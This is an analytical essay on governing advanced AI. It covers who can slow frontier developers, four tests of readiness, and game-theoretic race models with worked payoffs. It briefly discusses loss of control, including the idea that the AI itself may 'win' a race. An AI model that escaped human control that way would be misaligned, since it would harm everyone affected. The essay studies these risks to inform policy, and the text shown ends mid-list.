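# Who can be relied on to govern advanced AI, and how incentives shape those in power

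## What it would mean for someone to be ready to govern advanced AI

Advanced AI means today's most capable AI models and the stronger ones that companies are trying to build next, up to superintelligence, a system far more capable than people. Governing it means deciding who may build such systems, how fast and on what conditions, and enforcing those decisions. On 30 November 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three leading AI companies, called within hours of one another for limits on AI, as VandeHei and Allen reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026). They were asking someone else to restrain them. It is unclear who would do so, although many people assume that some responsible group already governs AI, whether company leaders, their safety staff or public officials.

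The main argument against the common assumption is that incentives from competition and institutions determine who gains the most influence over AI and shape what those people do, so even well-meaning leaders speed up development.

### Who can start, slow or stop development

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A small set of people and bodies can speed up, slow or stop each developer's work. These power-holders are the company's head, board, large investors and chip suppliers, and senior government officials.

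The head of an AI company decides when to begin training a model, how much computing power safety research gets, and whether to release the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide halt to the race to superintelligence, think this power would do almost nothing to slow that race. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, trying to shut the company down. They say OpenAI and its investor Microsoft would resist and might well replace him. If OpenAI did close, they expect that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the Chinese company DeepSeek or somebody else would carry on.

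A board can dismiss a company's chief executive, as OpenAI's did with Altman on 17 November 2023. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, and most of the directors behind the dismissal left (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). The episode only partly tests the prediction about Altman, because he meant to keep building, and nobody has seen how staff and investors would treat a chief executive who wanted to stop.

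An AI company's ownership structure determines how much pressure outsiders can put on it. Microsoft holds 27 percent of OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, holds 26 percent, but only the Foundation appoints the board (Pritchard, *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, 2026). Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, created five classes of common stock and offered one for sale (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026). Its founders keep 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and an independent trust can appoint a majority of the directors. After a close reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

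Founders elsewhere have similar protection. *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play* (Tian, 2026) points out that extra votes let Alphabet's founders fund bets that took a decade to pay off, but that in many other companies such votes entrenched failure. An AI company's founder with this protection would be free to give up profit for safety, but nobody could insist that they do so.

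Investors and suppliers control the money and hardware that AI developers need. A chip maker could slow a developer badly by withholding its products, but it would lose sales. Large contracts already signed also discourage a developer from slowing down, because a slower business would find it hard to pay for them. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it had on hand.

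Only governments can impose rules on every developer in a country at once. They can require tests, forbid a release or restrict chip exports. Their authority mostly ends at the border, and no power-holder can stop development everywhere alone. Governments are also slow. Eleven weeks after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, first called for slowing AI development, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

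### Four tests of readiness

A person or body is ready to govern advanced AI if it passes four tests:

- It is willing to restrain AI at a cost to itself.
- It is able to, with the knowledge to judge the risk and the means to act on that judgement.
- It has the authority to act, and it answers to others for how it uses that authority.
- It is likely to stay willing, able and answerable under pressure.

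We can tell whether someone is willing to show restraint only when it requires giving something up. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. This is the right kind of evidence, though an outsider would want to know how much the company gave up.

Developers know much more about advanced AI than anyone else. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence, with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. According to the report, developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose in training and how a model performed on internal tests, but they keep much of this to themselves. Independent researchers cannot simply repeat the work, because a leading model costs hundreds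 of millions of dollars to develop. Yet even developers often cannot trace why a model gives a particular answer, and tests before release do not reliably find dangerous capabilities.

Skill and good intentions do not give someone the authority to govern AI. Amodei proposed pacing, or deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. Karpf (2026) then asked, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, who should do the pacing and whether the industry should police itself at all. Even if a company head paced AI very well, the people who bear the risk would not have given that person a mandate and could not vote them out.

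In 2023, OpenAI's board had the authority to dismiss its chief executive and was willing to use it, but it lacked the staying power to make the decision last more than four days.

The test of authority also separates self-governance from external governance. Under self-governance, a company sets its own rules, checks its own compliance and can change the rules by itself. External governance comes from a body the company cannot overrule, such as a legislature, regulator or court. A voluntary commitment, a public promise that carries no legal penalty of its own if broken, counts as self-governance even when a president takes part. On 29 September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies and Donald Trump signed an accord at the White House. According to Görgen's *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026), the companies' own boards handle the audits under the accord's "morally binding"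 terms, and no public authority receives reports or can impose sanctions. Three weeks later, VandeHei and Allen's *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (2026) described the leading companies as creating a national structure to govern themselves.

Some arrangements fall in between, such as embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access inside an AI company. Anthropic has let them in voluntarily, and Amodei now proposes that the law require them. External governance can also fail through regulatory capture, in which a regulator or rule comes to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, made this charge against Amodei's proposals, arguing that small companies can't absorb the fixed costs as big ones can.

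### Counting on somebody else

In *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares report that policymakers in Washington often think the AI companies have their systems under control, while people in the industry regularly say that regulation will fix the problem. This habit helps to explain why so few people worry about who passes these tests. Their sharpest example is the head of Google, who called the risk of human extinction "actually pretty high" and argued that the higher it gets, the more likely humanity is to rally and prevent the catastrophe. In their view, officials likewise assume that someone else will solve the problem whenever they say that the country must win the race, because nobody can win a race to superintelligence unless somebody has solved the technical problem of controlling it.

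This testimony comes from two campaigners describing their own meetings, most of it from 2025, and they qualify it themselves. An adviser told them that Congress mostly did not believe the companies were working on superintelligence. If so, the officials may have been thinking of a race for better chatbots. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who disagrees with the campaigners about nearly everything else, gives the same report from the industry's side. In *V. Parting Thoughts*, the close of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that the United States should lead in AI and calls proposals for an indefinite pause naive. He also writes that "there is no crack team coming to handle this", only a few people behind the scenes trying to keep things from falling apart.

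The four tests make the habit easy to understand. Engineers lack the authority and officials lack the knowledge. Because each group can see that the other has what it is missing, it can easily assume that the other is handling the problem.

### Why competition leaves safety short

An AI race is a competition in which each developer or state expects a large advantage from reaching a capability first. This tends to create a collective-action problem, in which all would gain if all held back, but each has a reason not to hold back alone. Suppose two companies would both like three more months of testing. If only one waits, it loses customers and the world gets an under-tested model anyway. So both release, though neither is reckless or mistaken about the danger. Researchers use formal models of races to work out when this reasoning holds and when it fails.

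A race to the bottom is competition that pushes every party to spend less on safety than it would if the others also spent more. Amodei accepted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can produce one. He argues that there can also be a race to the top, in which one developer's good practice leads its rivals to improve theirs. He uses hiring to explain how this works. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies take much more interest in the practice after a few recruits have done so. He admits that a developer influences its rivals more when it is at the front of the field, but that being there also makes the whole field go faster.

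Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman defend competition on other grounds in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They say it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why markets may nonetheless produce too little safety. When harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, a company has less reason to spend money on preventing it. Much of the harm also falls on third parties. If an AI system helps someone make intimate images of a person without consent, the harm to the victim adds nothing to the cost of developing the product. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious one. Governments can face the same trade-off when they see AI as a strategic asset and doubt that other countries will match their restraint.

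Lawsuits could correct some of this, but nobody yet knows how well existing liability law fits harms from AI. Model developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility, and a victim may be unable to connect the harm to any one design choice. Regulation has trouble keeping up because the best systems improve from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence on whether those measures work in the long run.

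Commercial pressures encourage some kinds of safety work more than others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) distinguishes ordinary product failures from rare catastrophes. A model that invents facts loses customers, and banks won't use it in their core business, so companies have a competitive reason to fix the problem. Protecting against a rare catastrophe brings no such reliable advantage. Many AI start-ups also run at enormous losses, and their managers worry much more about falling behind and losing investors than about the remote prospect of a lawsuit.

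Trout adds that rivals can copy a company's safety research without paying for it. Amodei counts this copying as a benefit of the race to the top. It does benefit the public, but it also weakens each company's reason to fund the research.

Trout's evidence that companies neglect catastrophic risks includes a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. The survey measures opinion, not spending. Trout also argues for compulsory insurance while working for a company that underwrites AI risk. The distinction between the two kinds of accident is persuasive even without the survey.

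### Pressure, selection and shaping

People who make the incentive argument often fail to distinguish three claims. The first is about pressure on present choices, in which the rewards and penalties attached to a post favour speed, whoever holds it. The second is about selection, in which people or firms with certain traits gain or keep power while others drop out. The third is about shaping, in which holding a position changes what a person does or believes. The political scientist Brian Klaas draws a similar distinction in *Corruptible*, for which he interviewed more than 500 powerful people. He asks whether power corrupts, whether corrupt people seek it, or whether badly designed systems are at fault.

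None of the three claims about AI requires bad character, although Klaas writes about corruption. On pressure, *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a comparative case study that covers OpenAI and Meta, concludes that competition might weaken ethical oversight even in organisations committed to safety. An anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected the judgements of 272 experts, expected market forces to push firms into releasing models even when they understand internally that outsized harms are probable. Selection can work on honest differences of opinion, because a sincere optimist about AI safety will start an AI company more readily than an equally sincere pessimist. And a person who spends years explaining to investors why the plan is safe may become more confident of its safety than the evidence warrants.

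Yudkowsky and Soares go further and say that top AI executives do not seem honest or rule-abiding. The incentive argument does not depend on this claim about character.

The three claims lead to different predictions about what happens if a more cautious person takes over a frontier developer. If pressure is the main force, little changes, because the newcomer faces the same rivals and the same leases. Conduct will shift only when the incentives do, for instance through a law that binds every developer. If selection is the main force, the newcomer behaves differently, but the company either replaces them or loses ground to a faster competitor. If shaping is the main force, the newcomer stays in the post and starts out cautious, but drifts over the years towards the predecessor's views.

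It is also possible that a better leader makes a large and lasting difference. Amodei's case for Anthropic relies on this, since he holds that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. The company's prospectus is hard to reconcile with that much freedom of choice. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that it would not pace the frontier on its own, and that it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. About a month later, however, Anthropic announced a six-week delay in training its next model, though no law required it.

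### What each kind of evidence can show

A formal model can show that a race to the bottom follows from certain assumptions, and how much those assumptions must change to stop it, but it can't establish whether they fit real companies. Experiments come closest to establishing cause because researchers can vary power or rivalry while holding other conditions fixed, but the stakes are small and the participants seldom lead organizations. Studies of politicians and executives provide direct evidence about how people are selected for power and how power shapes them, but mostly in settings unrelated to AI.

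The record of AI companies and governments shows how they acted when real money and pressure were involved, but it is short, and nobody can rerun OpenAI's November 2023 crisis with a different board. Leaders' public statements are weak evidence of what they will do, though they are stronger evidence when they go against the leaders' own interests. Older dangerous industries offer decades of results under both self-regulation and outside regulation. How well those results apply to AI depends on whether AI accidents will be as visible, and as easy to survive and learn from, as accidents in those industries.

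## Formal models of a race between AI developers

The simplest model of an AI race has two developers, A and B, who each make one choice. A developer can restrain itself, for example by testing a model for three more months, or it can race. Game theorists put a number on how much each side likes each of the four possible outcomes and set the numbers out in a table. In the tables below, each cell gives A's payoff and then B's. This game is a prisoner's dilemma:

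| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Developer A does better by racing, whatever developer B does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Trust cannot help, because A would race even if it were certain that B would hold back. A fine of more than 1 for racing would help, because each developer would then do better by holding back, whatever the other did.

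Changing two of the numbers turns the game into a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can bring down a stag together but only a rabbit apart:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does best by matching B's choice. Suppose A thinks B will restrain with probability p. Restraining gives A an expected payoff of 4p, and racing gives 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Restraint is at least as good when 4p ≥ 1 + 2p, or when p is at least 50 percent. If both developers are that confident in each other, they can both hold back, and neither has a reason to race. If each expects the other to race, that fear alone leads both to race.

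In a stag hunt, a developer would rather have both sides hold back than race past a restrained rival, so inspections and believable promises could be enough to stop the race. In a prisoner's dilemma that preference is reversed, and the same measures would need to be backed by penalties.

### Choosing how much safety to give up

Models that offer only a choice between racing and restraint leave out how careful developers decide to be. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race in which each team picks a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Chance sets each team's capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with a probability equal to the winning team's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

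A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds a rival winning. A team with enmity 0 does not care who builds the AI as long as there is no disaster. For a team with enmity 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, and call the gap between them the lead. The second team can overtake only by setting its safety below the leader's by more than the lead. If it does, its AI works with a probability just under s − lead, and that is also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the second team. So overtaking pays only when

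s − lead > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > lead/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without making it worthwhile for the rival to overtake. It therefore chooses

s = min(1, lead/e).

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.1, so the risk of disaster is 90%. Reducing enmity to 0.2 raises the safety level to 0.5 and lowers the risk to 50%. If enmity is 0.1 or lower, the leader can take every precaution.

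The leader in this model would prefer to be fully safe, and it cuts precautions only because a rival is close behind. But enmity depends on a person's values, which differ from one person to another, so character matters even in a model designed to show the force of competition. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their derivation uses only the second team's. A leader who bears its rival no ill will must therefore still cut safety if the rival hates losing, unless the leader is willing to lose the race. Replacing the head of the leading company with a kinder person would do little in this model. Building trust with the company in second place would do more, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest doing so through shared technology, joint projects and mergers.

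The two teams above know everything about each other. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know nobody's, including their own. They thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to total ignorance, because they knew their resources but had little idea how hard AI would be. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
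|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The maximum capability, µ, measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners, since dropping all precautions adds only 1 to a team's score. When µ is high, skimping on safety gains a team little, so the risk is lower. Extra teams usually raise the risk, but they can lower it when µ is high and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

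In this model, the race is always safest when teams do not know where they stand, because they cannot tell whether a small cut in safety would win it for them. Armstrong and colleagues call this a case of harmful information, and it seems to count against requiring AI companies to disclose what their systems can do. But the result depends on the assumption that each team chooses its safety level once and cannot change it.

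### More firms, and firms that race at a loss

Capability in that model is a matter of luck, whereas in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, it depends on how firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed improves a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Investing in safety lowers the chance that AGI brings "doom", a catastrophe that hits every firm, but it delays AGI's arrival.

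If the industry's total resources are fixed, having more firms share them leads the firms to put more of those resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to bring doom. Competition normally serves customers well, but the three economists think it does harm here because the reward for being first is enormous.

They also identify a critical number of firms above which each firm expects AGI to leave it worse off on average, even if it wins the race, but races anyway. With fewer firms, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. An example with invented numbers shows why a firm would race at an expected loss. Suppose that AGI brings doom 20 percent of the time, that doom gives every firm a payoff of −100, that the winner gets 15 if there is no doom, and that every firm gets 0 if nobody builds AGI. The winner can expect 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 100, or −8, while a firm that stays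 out as another builds AGI can expect −20. If two equal firms race, each can expect −14, halfway between. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but once a rival is building it, a firm does better by racing than by staying out. In an interview with her policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda said of such firms that "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

In the example, a firm most prefers that all firms hold back, then that it races alone, then that all race, and last that it alone holds back. These are the preferences in a stag hunt, so two firms that trusted each other could both hold back. Trust is harder to establish among many firms. If a firm thinks each of nine rivals is 90 percent likely to hold back, independently of the others, it should put the chance that all nine will at only 39 percent.

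This could explain why the heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe while spending billions to build the technology, and why some of them ask for regulation. A rule that binds every firm relieves each of the pressure to give up safety to keep pace. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may therefore support common rules for reasons other than public spirit. A request for regulation can be both sincere and self-interested. The model can't be used to determine whether a particular request is sincere, because a firm hoping to burden its smaller rivals through regulatory capture would ask for much the same thing.

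If even one firm credibly commits to more safety and less speed, its rivals should respond by slowing down, and all of them can end up better off. The commitment has to be hard to reverse, because a rival that expects the firm to speed up again next quarter has no reason to slow down.

Limits on resources are less dependable. In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the chance of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms spend some of them on safety. A cap on computing power would then delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it came. When there are many firms, the same cap would reduce the danger. A government would need to know which side of the critical number the industry was on, and it can't learn that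 from a theoretical model. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, and the economists also see merit in a cautious public AI project. Having fewer competitors would give each one more power, which is one of the dangers Altman and Brockman say competition prevents.

### How much one developer's restraint achieves

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the size of some of these effects. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. If they race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If they follow a common rule that serves their joint interest, it lasts 69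 months and the chance is about 4 percent.

Two forces explain the difference between those outcomes. A developer that speeds up improves its odds of winning the commercial prize, and it bears only part of the danger it adds, because a catastrophe would also ruin its rivals. Gan removes the two forces from the model in each possible order and, averaging the results, attributes about 65 percent of the gap in risk to the contest for the prize.

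These figures are much less reliable than they look. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest at whatever level would make developers race that fast, which ruled out finding that the contest was weak. If the catastrophe risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest's share falls to 44 percent. If the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest fits the assumed behaviour.

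The comparisons between policies are more informative. When one developer alone adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets much less than the full benefit of a common rule. The direction of this effect agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, but its size is discouraging. Without a limit on speed, requiring every developer to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power lowers the risk only from 75 to 54 percent. Gan concludes that the audits in the accord that company heads signed at the White House in September 2026 may reduce risk, but that each company still gains as much from speed as before.

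Gan also finds that if every developer published its research immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its own work added, because that work would advance everybody. Developers would then slow down to the coordinated pace without any rule requiring it. Gan notes that in practice developers publish late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

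### Developers that copy what works

These models assume that developers calculate their best move. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that developers imitate whoever is doing well. This approach comes from evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed to study how behaviour spreads through a population.

The simulated population has 100 developers, who race in pairs. Each race takes many rounds. Developers earn a small benefit each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A developer that ignores safety saves the cost of precautions and moves s times as fast as a safe one, but it has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Some developers always take precautions, some never do, and others start safe and then copy whatever their rival did in the previous round.

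When the race is short, the prize outweighs everything else, and two comparisons settle the outcome. The first concerns what is best for the group. Two unsafe developers finish s times sooner than two safe ones, but each keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p. Safety is therefore better for the group when s(1 − p) < 1, or

p > 1 − 1/s.

The second concerns what spreads by imitation. An unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one and half of it from another unsafe one. A safe developer takes half from another safe one and nothing from an unsafe one. Counting both kinds of opponent equally, safety does better only when ½ > 1½ × s(1 − p), or

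p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If ignoring safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Regulation helps only between them, in what Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, where everyone would be better off if all developers acted safely but unsafe conduct spreads anyway. Above 0.78, the danger is great enough to keep developers careful without a regulator. Below 0.33, the group gains from taking the risk, so a rule against it would do harm.

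In a long race, the steady benefit of each round matters more than in a short one, so safe developers and those who copy their rivals take over the population. The difference matters for AI because people in the industry disagree about how far away the finish is. A company head who expects superintelligence in two years faces the incentives of a short race, even if that forecast is wrong.

The claim that risk-taking below 0.33 is good for everyone covers only the developers, since the model averages benefits over the participants in the race. Han and colleagues report that their results hold when rivals share the setback, but the model leaves out members of the public, who stand to lose everything and win no prize. A 30 percent chance of failure may be a fair gamble for a start-up, but few people would accept the same chance of a disaster that also affected them.

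Later work by the same group, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), examines how to punish unsafe conduct. It finds that sanctions on all unsafe developers reduce harm in the dilemma zone but also suppress useful innovation below it. Sanctions that apply only to developers who have made a voluntary commitment reduce the harm without that side effect. These commitments work because somebody punishes developers who break them, and the voluntary commitments of real AI companies mostly lack such enforcement. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people in a laboratory version of the race adjusted their conduct to what their opponent had just done.

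### What changes when rivals can watch each other

Real companies can speed up and slow down as they learn about each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that choose their speed at every moment while safety knowledge advances steadily in the background. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays level with safety knowledge. Once that firm gets ahead, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and its likelihood grows with the gap. Fudenberg and Koh ask whether firms that care only about profit will pace themselves without a government to make them.

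When the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome. When it is moderate, racing and pacing are both stable, much as in a stag hunt. When it is high, pacing is stable but racing by both firms is not.

The boundaries depend on three quantities: the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit (α), the rate at which a rival's progress lowers it (β), and the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed (g). Pacing becomes possible when the effective rate of disaster reaches (1 − g)(α − β), and racing stops being stable when that rate passes (1 − g)α. If α is 2, β is 1 and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries, which makes restraint easier to sustain, and it also reduces the danger directly.

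Fudenberg and Koh work through a case at 0.9, inside the middle range. Both firms would be better off pacing. But if one firm has a small lead and its rival is certain to race, slowing down earns the leader 0.3396 for each unit of its current profit, against 0.3448 for racing on. That difference of under 2 percent is enough to keep the race going. Above the upper boundary, the danger is so great that a leader gains by slowing for a while even against a rival that never does.

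The model also overturns the finding that ignorance is safest. If a firm can hide a new system for some months before releasing it, it could break an understanding to go slowly and build up a lead before its rival noticed. A longer delay makes this more tempting, and in the middle range pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Armstrong's teams choose once, so information can only show them how close the race is. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react, and each holds back partly because the other would see it cheat. AI companies do adjust to one another from month to month, so Fudenberg and Koh's model looks closer to reality, and it gives embedded evaluators and disclosure rules a purpose they lack in the older model. Even then, openness helps only where the danger is high enough to make pacing worthwhile, because when the danger is low these firms race however much they can see.

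### Is AI really a race?

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, has argued for years that AI development may not be an ordinary arms race. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), she asked why people who feared a dangerous machine were quicker to consider building a better one first than to consider not building the dangerous one. In May 2023 she wrote in TIME that a country in an ordinary arms race can at least hope to win, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, in which case a country can lose by rushing.

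Grace accepts that companies are hurrying, but argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) that people can race without being in a situation that rewards it. She compares the companies to cities straining to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. A city has no reason to want the biggest horse just because its neighbours are pulling hard. The distinction matters because developers use the supposed race to justify risks to other people and to explain why they have not tried harder to reach an agreement.

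An August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, models the race as a game in which two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence. If neither does, nothing changes and both get 0. If one does, it either keeps control of the AI and wins, or loses control and both sides suffer doom. Suppose the payoff is 1 for winning, −1 for losing to the other side, and −9 for doom. The expected payoff from building alone is then (1 − q) − 9q, where q is the chance of doom. This is above 0 only if q is below 10 percent, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it. If the payoff for doom is −99 instead, the threshold falls to 1 percent.

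According to the post, most heads of Western frontier developers take the danger seriously enough that, given their own beliefs, they are in a stag hunt. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of doom at 10 percent or more. Sam Altman has said only that it is "not zero".

In a stag hunt, how easily the two sides could stop depends on how confident each must be that the other will stop too, and the required confidence varies a great deal. With the same payoffs and a 12 percent chance of doom, a side should hold back only if it is at least 81 percent sure that the other will. With a 20 percent chance of doom, it needs to be only 44 percent sure. The post is right that a worse defeat does not move the crossover, but it does raise the confidence required. If the loss from being beaten is 3 instead of 1, a side facing a 20 percent chance of doom must be 62 percent sure of its rival. Two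 governments that both want to stop could easily be less sure than that.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a similar conclusion about rival states with a different argument. They begin with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind: 4 for racing against a restrained rival, 3 for joint restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint against a racer. They then revise these numbers in steps. They lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because racing leaves less time and labour for safety research at each level of capability and raises the risk of war. This produces the prisoner's dilemma at the start of this section.

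Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum next dispute the claim by supporters of racing that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. They argue that rivals can steal the winning model or sabotage the data centres that run it. A very rapid improvement in AI might create a bigger lead, but it would also make the winner more likely to lose control of the system. They therefore lower the payoff for racing against a restrained rival from 4 to 3. They also raise the payoff for joint restraint from 3 to 5, because deterrence and international cooperation could reduce the risks further. The result is a stag hunt in which restraint is the better choice if the chance that the other side will also show restraint is at least one in three.

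The argument depends mostly on the last revision. Without it, a state does as well by racing as by holding back if its rival holds back, and better by racing if its rival races, so it still has no positive reason to hold back. With the revision, the result depends on how much cooperation would add, and the authors do not estimate how likely cooperation is. They say that only the order of the payoffs matters, and they take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

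People on the other side assert exactly that certainty. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote *Situational Awareness*, argues in a passage quoted in the post that any treaty would be extremely unstable, because breaking out of it would be too easy and a few months' lead could be permanent. Hunter Ash, also quoted there, argues that nuclear deterrence is not a reassuring precedent. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them and can strike back if attacked. Ash argues that building superintelligence is the same act as using it, and that a side that has held back has nothing to retaliate with.

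*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the same worry in mathematical form. If catastrophe would be equally bad whoever caused it, the harm appears on both sides of each player's comparison between rushing and holding back, so it cancels out. Only the fear of coming second is left, and both sides rush, however terrible the catastrophe. The payoffs in the philosophy teacher's post show when this reasoning works. The harm cancels if the rival will build superintelligence anyway, because the chance of doom is then the same whether or not the player joins in. It does not cancel if the rival would hold back, because the player's decision then determines whether there is any chance of doom. The two camps can therefore agree on the mathematics but disagree about what the rival would do.

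Evidence about the rival is therefore more useful here than another model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no real race between states was under way, because governments invested little in frontier AI and researchers still moved freely between countries. In October 2026 Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still judged that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American sprint could provoke China into racing. Their argument is about states and is less reassuring about companies, which are plainly competing already.

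### The assumptions that carry the result

Most of the models assume a large reward for finishing first. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of the field, notes that modellers have concentrated on winner-takes-all contests, and that AI need not develop that way. Companies could jointly test one another's systems or agree in advance to share extraordinary profits. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a first-mover advantage makes firms release AI too early, but that firms may also wait in order to learn from a rival's experiments. If the prize for being first is not big enough, the race to the bottom disappears from these models, and firms can instead move too slowly.

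The models also assume that slowing AI development makes it safer. People who favour speed argue that researchers learn how to control powerful AI mainly by studying it, so a delay would hold up safety research too. In Gan's equations, slowing down would raise the risk if all the danger came from using existing systems and none from training new ones, because people would be exposed to each system for longer. This doesn't happen in Gan's main results, which assume that half the danger comes from training new systems and that safety knowledge keeps growing during a delay. These assumptions are plausible but not based on measurement.

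Finally, every model treats a developer as a single mind with fixed values and beliefs, and none addresses which people the industry puts in charge. The payoffs in the philosophy teacher's post show how much a leader's beliefs matter. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a company head who puts the chance of doom at 2 percent is in a prisoner's dilemma, while one who puts it at 20 percent is in a stag hunt and has reason to seek an agreement. Leaders' personal stakes may differ as well. One reader of the post observed that fast progress could determine whether somebody now in charge dies of old age or lives more or less for ever.

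## How positions of power select and change the people who hold them

The race models give every developer fixed values and beliefs, but some companies outgrow others, boards replace leaders, and people change their minds once they have the job. The industry could therefore become less careful over the years even if the rewards for racing stayed the same.

### Investors choose which developers grow

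One argument holds that only companies that put profit first can stay at the frontier. It goes as follows:

1. Each generation of AI models needs far more computing power than the last, and few developers can pay for it themselves.
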